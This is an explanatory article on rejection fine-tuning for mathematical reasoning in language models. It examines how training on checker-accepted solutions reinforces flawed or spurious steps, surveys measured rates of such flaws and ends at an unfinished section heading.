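# How training on sampled correct solutions reinforces flawed reasoning steps, and how wrong solutions can correct it

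## Training a model on its own correct solutions

Rejection fine-tuning (RFT) is a way to improve a large language model at tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. The model generates many solutions to each problem, a program discards those that end in a wrong answer, and the model trains on the rest. The basic method does not check the reasoning that leads to the answer. RFT took shape in 2022 and 2023, and *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (Deng, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes it as widely adopted for building training data in mathematical reasoning. The abbreviation can also stand for "reinforcement fine-tuning", a broader family of methods, as it does in *UFT* (2025).

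### One problem and several solutions

Much of the research uses GSM8K, a set of about 8,800 grade-school word problems that take two to eight calculations each. In a typical problem, reprinted in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024), Ken puts a box on a scale and pours in jelly beans until the scale shows 2 pounds. He adds enough brownies to triple the weight, then another 2 pounds of jelly beans, then enough gummy worms to double the weight. The task is to find the final weight of the box.

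A solution is a chain of reasoning, that is, a text that works through intermediate results and ends in a final answer. A step is one link of the chain, usually a sentence or a line with one intermediate result. Ken's box goes from 2 pounds to 6, then to 8, then to 16, so a good solution needs about four steps. A model that attempts the problem several times might produce solutions like these invented ones:

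| Solution | Final answer | Answer checker |
|---|---|---|
| The beans weigh 2 pounds. Tripling gives 2 × 3 = 6. More beans give 6 + 2 = 8. Doubling gives 8 × 2 = 16. | 16 | accepts |
| The beans weigh 2 pounds. The brownies add 3 × 2 = 6, which gives 8. More beans give 8 + 2 = 10. Doubling gives 10 × 2 = 20. | 20 | rejects |
| The beans weigh 2 pounds. The brownies weigh 3 × 2 = 6 pounds, so the box weighs 6. More beans give 6 + 2 = 8. Doubling gives 8 × 2 = 16. | 16 | accepts |

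The answer checker is a short program that extracts a solution's final answer, compares it with the known answer and returns 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Setlur and colleagues built theirs with text extraction and string matching. In this field, a solution is called correct if the checker returns 1. The last solution in the table therefore counts as correct, even though it gives the weight of the brownies as 6 pounds when it should be 4.

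The word policy comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves through trial and reward. It denotes the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over what comes next. Given Ken's problem and the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The sampling software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats, which is why one problem can yield many different solutions. The probability of a whole solution is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) sets out in a short review of the basics:

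$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \cdot \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

Here *x* is the problem, *y* the solution, *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>T</sub> its tokens, and θ the model's adjustable parameters. The probabilities of steps multiply in the same way. If the policy produces the four steps of the first solution with probabilities 0.9, 0.7, 0.95 and 0.9, each given the steps before it, it produces the whole solution about 54 percent of the time.

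### From a stronger model's solutions to the model's own

The method needs a model that already solves some of the problems, because the filter can only keep correct solutions that the model produces. The pipeline therefore normally begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect problems with worked solutions, from people or a more capable model, and adjust the parameters to make each token of each solution more probable. This stage can improve accuracy substantially. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model solved 11.0 percent of the GSM8K test problems when the prompt contained a few examples, and 35.9 percent after SFT on the GSM8K training set.

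Setlur and colleagues prompted two stronger models, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to write new problems resembling those in GSM8K and in MATH, a harder benchmark, and to solve them step by step. They removed duplicates and badly formatted texts, then trained smaller models on the rest. They also treated the stronger model's final answer to each new problem as the known answer, so the checker is only as reliable as that model, a limitation they acknowledge for harder problems.

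Next, the researchers sampled 100 solutions per problem from the fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math-7B at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how often sampling departs from the most probable token; at zero, the model gives essentially the same solution every time. The answer checker then removed the wrong solutions, and the researchers kept at most four of the rest per problem, chosen to differ from one another as much as possible. Finally, they went back to the pretrained model, before any fine-tuning, and trained it on these solutions with the same next-token objective.

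Earlier experiments by Yuan and colleagues, who named the method, support the preference for varied solutions. They too drew 100 samples per problem at a temperature of 0.7. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA produced an average of 53.3 correct solutions per problem, but only 5.25 different lists of equations. Training on one solution for each list, together with the original data, raised accuracy from 35.9 to 41.7 percent, and pooling samples from several models raised it to 49.3 percent. The 33-billion-parameter LLaMA produced more correct solutions per problem (88.7) but fewer different lists of equations (2.78), and it gained nothing from RFT, which suggests that more copies of the same reasoning add little.

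Besides checking the final answer, their filter ran every calculation through Python and removed solutions with arithmetic errors. This catches a line such as 3 × 2 = 7 but would miss the false line about Ken's brownies, where the quantity is wrong even though the multiplication is right.

The method goes back to *STaR* ("Self-Taught Reasoner") by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), which trains a model in a loop. In each round, the model generates reasoning, the original model is fine-tuned on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and the improved model starts the next round. With GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, *STaR* reached only 10.1 percent accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 5.8 percent for the same model trained to give answers without reasoning. The design is still used. *CUA-Master* (2026), a system of agents that operate a computer, fine-tunes on runs that have passed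 verification, restarting from the same base model each round with the new data added, and then continues with reinforcement learning.

### Why this counts as reinforcement learning

RFT looks like imitation, since the model learns to reproduce texts from a fixed collection. It is also, to a good approximation, reinforcement learning with a very simple reward. Let *r*(*x*, *y*) be 1 if the checker accepts solution *y* and 0 if it rejects it. The goal is to maximize the expected reward, which with this choice of *r* is just the probability of a right answer:

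$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

To improve the policy, a training program needs the gradient of *J*, the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises *J* fastest. The reward does not depend on the parameters, so only the probabilities change. The gradient of a logarithm is ∇log π = ∇π / π, and replacing ∇π by π ∇log π turns the sum back into an average over solutions that the policy generates:

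$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\right]$$

This is the policy gradient, the reward times the gradient of the log-probability. Suppose that 40 out of 100 sampled solutions to Ken's problem end in 16. The gradient estimate then has 40 non-zero terms, each of which pushes up the probability of one correct solution. The other 60 terms are zero, so deleting the wrong solutions and imitating the rest gives a gradient in the same direction, as Zelikman and colleagues pointed out for STaR. The wrong solutions lose probability only indirectly, because all the probabilities must sum to one.

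What happens inside a correct solution follows from the product formula above. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so

$$r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

and the single reward for the final answer multiplies every term. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) expresses this as a coefficient for each token, which for RFT is 1 throughout a correct solution and 0 throughout a wrong one. In the third solution to Ken's problem, the false statement about the brownies receives exactly the same weight as the doubling at the end. Equal weight does not imply equal movement, however. A token that the policy already produces almost every time has hardly any room to rise, whereas an unusual one has a lot.

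RFT matches the policy gradient exactly only at the start of training. The policy gradient formula requires solutions sampled from the current policy, but RFT keeps using a fixed set while the policy moves away from the model that generated it. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that imitating filtered data then maximizes a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) spells out the proof. Let *u* be the ratio of a solution's probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one. The true objective is the average of *u* times the reward over the old samples. Since *u* is always at least 1 + log *u*, replacing *u* with 1 + log *u* gives a lower bound, which is the log-likelihood of the correct solutions, apart from constants. The two expressions are equal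 when *u* is 1. When a solution has become three times as probable, *u* is 3 but 1 + log *u* is only about 2.1, so the approximation worsens as training proceeds.

Keeping at most four solutions per problem also departs from the formula. Without this limit, a problem that the model solves 90 times in 100 would contribute 18 times as many solutions as one that it solves 5 times in 100.

### Offline and online training

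RFT in this form is offline, meaning that all the sampling happens before the training. The online counterpart is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic checker supplies the reward. The program samples solutions to a batch of problems, scores them, updates the policy, and samples the next batch from the updated policy. RLVR normally uses wrong solutions as well. A common method is to subtract the average reward of all the solutions to the same problem from each solution's reward. If 40 of 100 solutions are correct, the average is 0.4, so each correct solution gets a weight of +0.6 and each wrong one a weight of −0.4, and training directly makes the wrong ones less likely. GRPO, a widely used algorithm for RLVR, works on this principle.

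The offline and online methods differ in how fresh their samples are and in whether they use wrong solutions. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that helps to separate the effects of these two differences. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with RAFT, a version of rejection fine-tuning that keeps resampling from the current model but still learns only from correct solutions. Average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 23.6 to 52.3 percent, against 56.3 for GRPO. When they added two standard corrections for slightly outdated samples, RAFT reached 56.1. It also improved faster than GRPO early in training, before GRPO overtook it.

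On this evidence, wrong solutions contributed surprisingly little. Xiong and colleagues offer one explanation, that labels based only on the final answer may be too coarse because they penalize the good steps of a wrong solution along with the bad ones. But their benchmarks score final answers, so the comparison doesn't measure how either method affects the quality of the steps.

### Cheap answers and expensive steps

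RFT is appealing mostly because it is inexpensive. Checking an answer only requires comparing two numbers, so developers can sample as many solutions as their computers allow. A hundred solutions to each of the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K require about 747,000 answer checks, which a program can do easily. If each solution has four steps, as in Ken's problem, checking the reasoning would require about three million judgments. For each step, a person or another model would have to decide whether it is true and whether it follows. *UFT* identifies the cost of preparing this step-by-step feedback as the main drawback of training on it.

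Training only on correct solutions also has a technical advantage. An objective that lowers the probability of wrong solutions has no upper bound, because their log-probability can fall without limit, and careless use of it can ruin a model. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that removing the wrong solutions gives the objective an upper bound and makes training stable.

Because RFT discards every wrong solution, it also loses information about how the model fails. Deng and colleagues sampled repeatedly from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a large set of mathematics problems and found that it almost always solved about 40 percent of them and almost never solved about 18 percent. The second group gives RFT almost no correct solutions to train on. Among the remaining problems, some produced many different wrong answers, while others produced the same wrong answer repeatedly, which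 suggests a persistent misunderstanding.

The method also assumes, as Zelikman and colleagues acknowledged, that reasoning that leads to a right answer is better than reasoning that leads to a wrong one. This is plausible on average, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular step is sound. They had already seen the assumption fail when they sampled at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7 to obtain more data. Right answers with bad reasoning became much more frequent, and models trained on them were worse. In simple addition, the written working became meaningless. Yet Yuan and colleagues sampled larger models at 0.7 a year later and reported clear gains, so flawed reasoning in the data does not always prevent training from improving the model.

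Training reinforces spurious steps, the false or irrelevant steps in correct solutions, as much as the steps that led to the answer. Does this make spurious steps more frequent and the model worse at new problems? Can the wrong solutions, which RFT discards, be used to identify which steps help and which hurt?

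## What a spurious step is and how often correct solutions contain one

Researchers use "spurious" in more than one sense. Setlur and colleagues describe spurious steps as incorrect or irrelevant, but for an experiment they picked steps from which the model usually went on to a wrong answer. A step can fit either description without fitting the other.

### Invalid, irrelevant and harmful steps

A step is invalid if it is false or does not follow from what comes before it. It is irrelevant if the final answer does not depend on it, even if it is true. It is harmful if it makes the model less likely to reach the right answer. A careful reader can judge validity and relevance from the text alone. Harm also depends on the model that continues the text, and researchers estimate it by sampling many continuations from the same point.

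Two solutions that Setlur and colleagues print in an appendix show that these properties don't always occur together. In one problem, Betty wants a wallet that costs $100 and has half the money. Her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give her twice as much. How much more does she need? The model's solution correctly calculates that the grandparents give $30 and the gifts total $45. It then claims that Betty needs 100 × 2 = 200 dollars in total. The next line divides 100 by 2 to get 50, and the solution ends with the correct answer, 50 − 45 = 5. The multiplication is correct, but the claim is false because the wallet costs $100. Nothing later uses the 200, so deleting the line would leave a sound solution.

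In the other problem, Kimber is making pizza with 10 cups of water, 16 cups of flour and half as many teaspoons of salt as cups of flour. The task is to add the three numbers. Half of 16 is 8, and 10 + 16 + 8 = 34. The model's solution reaches 8 without halving 16. It converts at 16 teaspoons to a cup (a US cup holds 48), divides 128, a number with no source in the problem, by 16, and gets 8 cups of salt. After adding the amounts to get 34, it recalculates the salt as 128 / 6 = 21.33 cups, but doesn't use this result and answers 34. Here the answer does depend on a false step, because the 8 comes from the wrong conversion.

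Kimber's conversion probably raised the chance of a right answer on this problem, because it supplied the 8 needed for the total. On almost any other recipe, believing that a cup is 16 teaspoons would lead to a wrong answer. Setlur and colleagues worry about this pattern, arguing that such steps can lead a model to the right answer on some training problems and to a wrong one on others. How harmful a step is therefore depends on which problems are chosen as well as on the model.

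The table gives the main combinations. The examples from Ken's problem are invented, and the effects in the last column are plausible guesses.

| Step | Valid? | Does the answer rest on it? | Effect on the chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ken: tripling 2 pounds gives 6 | yes | yes | raises it |
| Ken: a pound is 16 ounces (never used again) | yes | no | little or none |
| Ken: convert everything to ounces (32, 96, 128, 256), then back to pounds | yes | yes | lowers it for a model that slips on larger numbers |
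| Betty: she needs $200 in total | no | no | probably lowers it |
| Kimber: a cup is 16 teaspoons, so 128 / 16 = 8 | no | yes | raises it here, lowers it elsewhere |
| Ken: the brownies add 6 pounds, which gives 8 | no | yes | lowers it |

From here on, a spurious step is any false or irrelevant step in a correct solution, whatever its effect. A flawed positive is a correct solution with at least one invalid step. Betty's and Kimber's solutions are both flawed positives. A solution whose only fault is a true but irrelevant remark about ounces contains a spurious step but is not a flawed positive. Studies of how often correct solutions contain spurious steps look for flawed reasoning, so they generally miss steps that are true but irrelevant. They also don't measure whether the flaws they find do any harm.

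### Unfaithful reasoning and checker errors

Reasoning is unfaithful when the text does not reflect what produced the answer. A model might recall that the answer to Ken's problem is 16 and then write a flawless derivation, which would be unfaithful but contain no spurious steps. If a model really does calculate with a false conversion, its text is faithful even though the reasoning is bad. A reader can find an invalid step in the text, but testing faithfulness takes experiments on the model. The two faults can also occur together. Kimber's 128 looks as if the model worked backwards from the 8 it needed, though we can't tell from the text whether it did.

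Flawed positives are different from checker errors, in which the answer checker accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one. Many papers call flawed positives "false positives", which is a little misleading, because their final answers are right and the checker is correct to accept them. The appendix by Setlur and colleagues seems to contain an actual checker error. The problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 1AB3 has. The model's solution writes each of the four symbols as four binary digits and counts 16, and the appendix lists it among the correct solutions. But the first four digits are 0001, and leading zeros don't count, so the right answer is 13. Presumably the stronger model that supplied the reference answer had made the same mistake. A more reliable reference answer would remove this solution from the training data, but no improvement in checking final answers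 would remove the one with Betty's $200.

### Six kinds of flaw

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) classify flawed positives in detail. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers, then collected four of its solutions to each of 170 problems from four mathematics benchmarks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro generated a preliminary list of flaws. Four annotators with advanced mathematical training then examined the solutions, sorted the flawed ones and described any that did not fit the list. They discarded five problems, four of them because the mathematics was too advanced for the annotators or they could not be sure they had understood the solution.

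| Kind of flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by *x* without checking that *x* is not zero; it happens to be 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Tests *n* = 1, 2, 3 and declares that *n*² + *n* is always even | 21 |
| Miracle step | After some confused working, writes the correct *x* = 1003 without justification | 21 |
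| Unverified assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which turns out to be the case that gives the largest area | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Finds *x* = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

These flaws vary widely in seriousness. The most frequent kind is often a lapse of rigor, for which a teacher might deduct a point. Dividing by *x* without checking that it is nonzero still gives the right answer on most problems, while crossing out digits almost never does. Betty's $200 would count as an irrelevant error, and Kimber's conversion probably as a numerical coincidence.

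Such a flaw can be hard to notice, as a longer example of numerical coincidence shows. A process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. After six applications the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. The model's solution undoes the movements one at a time but counts each movement as a whole application, so it reverses the process twice instead of six times. The answer is still right because two applications happen to return every point to its original position. Undoing two therefore gives the same point as undoing six. The same method would generally fail for a process without this property.

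One solution can also combine several flaws. When asked for all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation, the model tried two pairs that failed, then gave the correct pair, *f*(*n*) = *n* and *g*(*n*) = 1, without deriving it. It checked this pair only for *n* = 1 before asserting that it held for all *n*. It then miscalculated a term while trying to prove that no other pair works, but this error did not affect the answer.

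### Where miracle steps come from

A model sometimes writes down the right answer even though its reasoning has led nowhere. Mang and colleagues tested whether the model could produce the answer without any reasoning. They made it give only a final answer and listed its 64 best candidates using beam search, which keeps the most probable continuations at each point instead of drawing one at random. The right answer was among the 64 for 83 percent of the problems on which the model had produced miracle steps, and for 63 percent of those on which its solutions had other kinds of flaw.

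Lucky guessing does not explain rates this high. Answers in AIME, an American competition whose problems the study uses, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one about 6 percent of the time. Across the four benchmarks, the list contained the right answer for 33 to 73 percent of problems. The problems in the harder benchmarks were also hard for the model, which solved fewer than 20 percent of them at the first attempt even with written reasoning. The researchers think memorization contributes. On this account, the model saw some of these questions with their answers in its original training data and can recall the answers but not derive them. When its solution is failing, the model jumps to the answer it remembers.

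The evidence for this is suggestive, and the researchers call the link with memorization correlational. If the probe used the 21 miracle-step solutions from the taxonomy, the gap of 20 percentage points is about four cases. The comparison is also with other flawed solutions, but the rate for sound solutions would be at least as informative. A stronger test would use problems newer than the model's training data. If miracle steps became rare on those problems while other flaws did not, that would be strong evidence of memorization.

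### How often correct solutions are flawed

The share of solutions with right answers that contain an erroneous step (flawed positives) ranges from a few percent to more than half. *ProcessBench* (2024), a collection of 3,400 test cases for finding errors in mathematical reasoning, reports rates of 3.5 and 18.8 percent on its two easier problem sets, 32.2 percent on OlympiadBench, and 51.8 percent on Omni-MATH, which is also at olympiad level. No model was much worse than the rest, but all had higher rates on harder problems.

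Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, found the same pattern when human annotators checked solutions step by step for skipped reasoning, logical errors, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts. On AIME problems, general-purpose Llama models had higher false-positive rates than Qwen models specialized in mathematics. Even the 70-billion-parameter Llama did worse than a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, mainly because it skipped reasoning and made logical errors more often. In one solution, it described what one would have to calculate in seven headed steps, then gave the correct answer, 245, without calculating anything.

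Wang and colleagues drew up to 256 solutions per problem and used a separate model to choose the most promising one. The gap between apparent and human-checked accuracy persisted no matter how many they drew. The share of flawed solutions was substantially higher when they counted a problem as solved if any sampled solution had the right answer, a criterion much like the filter used in rejection fine-tuning.

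Mang and colleagues report judgments from human annotators and from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they used as an automatic judge for larger experiments. The counts below combine the model described above, which was rewarded only for right answers, with a second version trained on a reward for sound reasoning. Annotators found flaws in 152 of the first model's 403 correct solutions, or 38 percent.

| Benchmark | Correct solutions | Flawed according to annotators | Flawed according to Gemini |
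|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 316 | 44 (14%) | 94 (30%) |
| AIME 2024 | 71 | 29 (41%) | 36 (51%) |
| AMC 2023 | 236 | 107 (45%) | 122 (52%) |
| OlympiadBench | 236 | 124 (53%) | 136 (58%) |

More capable models also produce flawed positives. Mang and colleagues collected 32 questions that their small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never by sound reasoning. Four leading models from September 2025 answered each question once, and people checked their reasoning. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct solutions (14 percent), 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27 (30 percent), 11 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 26 (42 percent) and 12 of o4-mini's 25 (48 percent). On a question about how many pairs of positive numbers satisfy an equation, Claude found the right pair by trial, listed a few alternatives that failed and stated that there were no others. GPT-5 overlooked a possible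 zero denominator on the same question.

These figures show that the best models of the time had this problem, but not how often it usually occurs, because the researchers chose questions that invite flawed solutions. The figures are also imprecise, since 4 in 29 is compatible with a true rate between about 5 and 31 percent. The rate for o4-mini may be too high because its terse answers often left out steps that annotators needed to see.

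*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) reports the highest figures for ordinary problems, with flawed reasoning in 50 to 69 percent of correct answers. The paper appeared in January 2026 but tested older, small models: Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The range covers each model's average over three tasks, only one of which is mathematical. On that task, the grade-school word problems of GSM8K, the rates were 44, 59 and 63 percent.

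### Why the rates differ so much

Difficulty explains much of the variation within each study. When a model finds fewer sound solutions to a harder problem, flawed ones can make up a larger share of its correct solutions without becoming more frequent. Suppose a model solves an easy problem soundly 60 percent of the time and reaches the right answer by a flawed route, such as recall or coincidence, another 3 percent of the time. About 5 percent of its correct solutions are then flawed. If sound solutions fall to 3 percent on a hard problem and flawed ones stay at 3 percent, the flawed share rises to one half.

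Advani found flaws in about half of the correct solutions to grade-school problems, while the figure in *ProcessBench* is 3.5 percent on its easiest set. Difficulty cannot explain this gap, but the two studies used different models and measured flaws differently. In Advani's study, three language models scored every step as 1 (correct), 0.5 (partly flawed) or 0 (wrong), and a solution counted as flawed if its average was below 0.8. A four-step solution with one wrong step or two partly flawed steps averages 0.75 and counts as flawed, while a six-step solution with one wrong step averages 0.83 and passes. The threshold is therefore stricter for short solutions, and some of what the paper calls "fundamentally flawed" reasoning may be small imperfections.

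Human annotators also differ on what counts as a flaw. Betty's $200 is a flaw under the classification by Mang and colleagues, which has a category for errors that do not affect the answer. Wang and colleagues let their annotators ignore minor errors of that sort, but evidently left them to judge what was minor, since two of the four flawed solutions they print contain errors that do not affect the result. In one, the model calculates the sum of the cube roots of 4 and 2, plus 1, as about 3.32 instead of about 3.85, but the solution uses only the whole-number part, which is 3 either way.

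Automatic judges tend to be stricter than people. In the counts from Mang and colleagues, Gemini missed only 9 of the 304 solutions that people considered flawed, but it flagged 388 in all, including 93 that people accepted, almost a quarter of the total. The researchers write that Gemini makes very few unfounded accusations, but their table does not support this. The excess is largest on MATH500, where Gemini's rate is more than twice the human one. One likely reason is that the prompt asks for "imprecise points" as well as errors and logical flaws. Where most solutions are sound, even a modest tendency to object to trivial faults can account for much of the measured rate.

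The human-checked figures are therefore the safer guide to what ends up in training data, and they vary with problem difficulty. Setlur and colleagues' limit of four correct solutions per problem gives hard problems extra weight in the training data, and a right answer is the weakest evidence of sound reasoning on those problems.

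## Why training on more correct solutions can strengthen spurious steps

Flawed solutions in the training data need not do any harm. A model could in principle learn mostly from their sound steps. Setlur and colleagues argue that it often learns the spurious ones too, and that this hurts it on new problems. Their argument has four premises:

1. The answer checker accepts correct solutions that contain spurious steps.
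2. Training on a solution raises the probability of all its steps, including the spurious ones.
3. The model learns to associate a spurious step with the valid step that comes after it.
4. On new problems, this association often leads to a wrong answer.

The checker almost certainly accepts spurious steps, given the counts of flawed positives. It follows from the objective that training makes these steps more probable, unless their probability is already close to one. The claims about association and about new problems need evidence, and they can't be true of every spurious step. The false conversion in the Kimber example would lead to wrong answers on other recipe problems, but a model that learns to state an unused total, as in the Betty example, may still answer correctly if no later step uses that total.

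### Causal confusion

Suppose a solution to problem *x* begins with some sound steps *h*, continues with a spurious step *s*, and then returns to a valid step *v*. Training raises the log-probability of the two steps together, which splits into two terms:

$$\log \pi_\theta(s, v \mid x, h) = \log \pi_\theta(s \mid x, h) + \log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, h, s)$$

Raising the first term makes the spurious step more frequent. Raising the second makes the valid step more likely to follow the spurious one, although the valid step may not depend on it. In Betty's solution, the correct step of halving the price comes just after the false total of $200, but it depends only on the problem. A model that learned to halve the price because it had just doubled it would fit this solution equally well.

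Setlur and colleagues call this causal confusion, a term from research on imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) illustrates it with a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A model trained on recordings of the driver may learn to brake when the light is on. This rule fits the recordings well, but it treats an effect of braking as the cause. A model that learned it would fail to brake when driving the car itself, because the light stays off until the model brakes.

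In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) induced the same error in simulated control tasks by giving the imitator additional information. The imitator then needed many more demonstrations to perform as well, or failed completely. They also discuss a self-driving system that received the car's past positions, which improved its predictions on held-out recordings of the expert but made its driving much worse. Low prediction error on expert data therefore doesn't show that a model has learned the right causes.

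The analogy with reasoning is imperfect. The braking model fails because its cue never appears, but a language model generates its own cues and can produce a spurious step it has learned. The greater danger is that it will produce that step on a problem where the step changes the answer. A direct test of causal confusion would delete a spurious step from a solution and measure how much the probability of the next valid step falls. Setlur and colleagues instead measure error rates and inspect some of the model's solutions, so their experiments provide more evidence of the harm than of this mechanism.

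### How flawed solutions can limit accuracy

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this process could produce a plateau. Suppose that of 100 solutions sampled from a model, 30 are correct and free of spurious steps (clean), 10 reach the correct answer but contain spurious steps (flawed), and 60 are wrong. The answer checker removes the 60 wrong solutions. If the model then learns to reproduce the remaining mixture perfectly, three quarters of its solutions will be clean and one quarter flawed. Suppose also that clean reasoning succeeds on 90 percent of new problems, flawed reasoning on 20 percent, and the reasoning in the wrong solutions on none.

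| Kind of reasoning | Share before training | Share after training | Success on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 30% | 75% | 90% |
| Flawed but correct | 10% | 25% | 20% |
| Wrong | 60% | 0% | 0% |

RFT raises accuracy on new problems from 29 percent (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2) to 72.5 percent (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2), but it also makes flawed reasoning two and a half times as frequent. Without the flawed solutions, accuracy would have reached 90 percent.

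Another round on the same problems leaves the ratio of clean to flawed solutions at 3 to 1, because the model now gets every problem right and the checker has nothing to remove. The first round didn't change this ratio either, because the checker removed only wrong solutions. Filtering makes flawed solutions more common among everything the model writes, but not among its correct solutions.

New problems can change the ratio of clean to flawed solutions, because flawed reasoning fails on most of them. If the model attempts 100 new problems, the checker keeps 67.5 clean solutions and 5 flawed ones on average. The flawed share of the training data drops to 7 percent, and a model that reproduces this mixture would solve about 85 percent of further problems. By this reasoning, adding new problems helps much more than sampling more solutions to old ones.

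The assumption of a perfect fit matters because it implies that the model reproduces each lucky solution in full, including the steps that happened to reach the right answer. In practice, a model may learn the flawed opening and then fail to reach the right answer, even on a problem from its training set. If flawed openings led to the right answer half as often as clean ones, a second round would reduce the flawed share from 25 to about 14 percent, and repeated filtering would gradually remove the flawed openings.

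### Why accuracy might fall

In this example more training never hurts, because the ratio of sound to flawed solutions never falls. For accuracy to fall as the dataset grows, the added solutions must be flawed more often than the earlier ones. Hard problems could produce such solutions. Suppose half of the training problems are like the ones above, while on the other half the model finds a sound solution 1 percent of the time and a flawed one that still reaches the right answer 2 percent of the time.

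With five samples per problem, nearly all the correct solutions come from the easier half, and about 28 percent of them are flawed. If the developers instead draw 100 samples per problem and keep at most four correct solutions for each, an easier problem contributes three sound solutions and one flawed one on average, and a hard problem contributes one sound and two flawed. Three out of seven solutions, or 43 percent, are then flawed. If the model's reasoning on new problems follows the same mixture, its accuracy falls from about 70 to 60 percent, even though the checker accepted every training solution.

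Selecting solutions for variety could also strengthen spurious steps. There are only a few sensible ways to work out the weight of Ken's box, but a solution can include any number of pointless steps. Suppose 30 sound solutions use three different lists of equations and 10 flawed ones use five others. Keeping one solution for each list would raise the flawed share from 10 in 40 to five in eight. Further sampling might make this worse, because the model would keep finding new pointless steps after it had run out of new sound methods.

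In counts by Yuan and colleagues, variety grew slowly as more solutions were sampled. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the average number of different equation lists per problem was 2.2 with 12 samples, 2.9 with 25, 3.9 with 50 and 5.3 with 100. The researchers didn't record whether the lists that appeared only with more sampling were worse. Many of these lists were probably harmless, since 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 counted as different, as did the same equations in another order.

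Their results also roughly test the idea that selecting for variety concentrates flaws. In one comparison, they trained models on all the correct solutions from 100 samples, without selecting for variety. If selection had concentrated flaws enough to matter, these models should have done better than the models trained on selected solutions. Performance was similar, and the models trained on selected solutions did better in three cases out of four. The comparison isn't decisive, because duplicates may themselves hurt performance and the researchers had already removed solutions with arithmetic errors.

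### Experiments on fixed sets of problems

Most of Setlur and colleagues' evidence comes from one 2024 model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, tested on GSM8K and MATH. They first found that, at every dataset size, training the model on up to four of its own correct solutions per problem led to fewer errors than training it on a single solution from a stronger model. At best, using the model's own solutions improved results about as much as doubling the number of problems. Adding suitable wrong solutions raised the reported gain to the equivalent of eight times as many problems.

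Doubling the dataset reduces errors only modestly. The researchers estimate that the error rate of models trained on the stronger models' solutions falls roughly as *D*<sup>−0.15</sup> on GSM8K and *D*<sup>−0.05</sup> on MATH, where *D* is the size of the dataset. Doubling *D* then reduces errors by about 10 percent on GSM8K and 3 percent on MATH. An error rate of 30 percent would fall to about 27 percent on GSM8K or 29 percent on MATH.

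Surprisingly, the weaker model's own solutions were better training material than the stronger models' solutions. Having several solutions per problem explains only part of the advantage, because the self-generated data still gave models that were more than 1 percent better when both datasets had one solution per problem. Setlur and colleagues attribute the rest to a model's own solutions being easier for it to learn. The pretrained model assigned them a higher probability than the stronger models' solutions. Earlier research suggests that a model tends to memorize texts that are hard to fit, and memorized solutions help little on new problems.

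The researchers then increased the number of solutions while keeping the problems fixed. For sets of 8,000 and 16,000 problems, they sampled correct solutions to build datasets of 10,000 to 50,000 solutions, in steps of 10,000. The largest dataset had about six solutions per problem for the smaller set and three for the larger. The error rate fell at first, then levelled off, and on GSM8K it rose again. It had kept falling when they added problems along with solutions, as expected from the calculation above.

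Setlur and colleagues attribute the plateau and the rise to spurious steps that the checker cannot detect. But they did not count the flawed solutions in the datasets of different sizes, so they couldn't show that the share of flaws rose with the error rate. Their explanation also doesn't easily explain the difference between the benchmarks. Models generally produce more flawed positives on harder problems, so we would expect more damage on MATH, yet the error rose on GSM8K. The model may still have been learning enough from additional MATH solutions to offset the harm.

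### Inserting misleading steps

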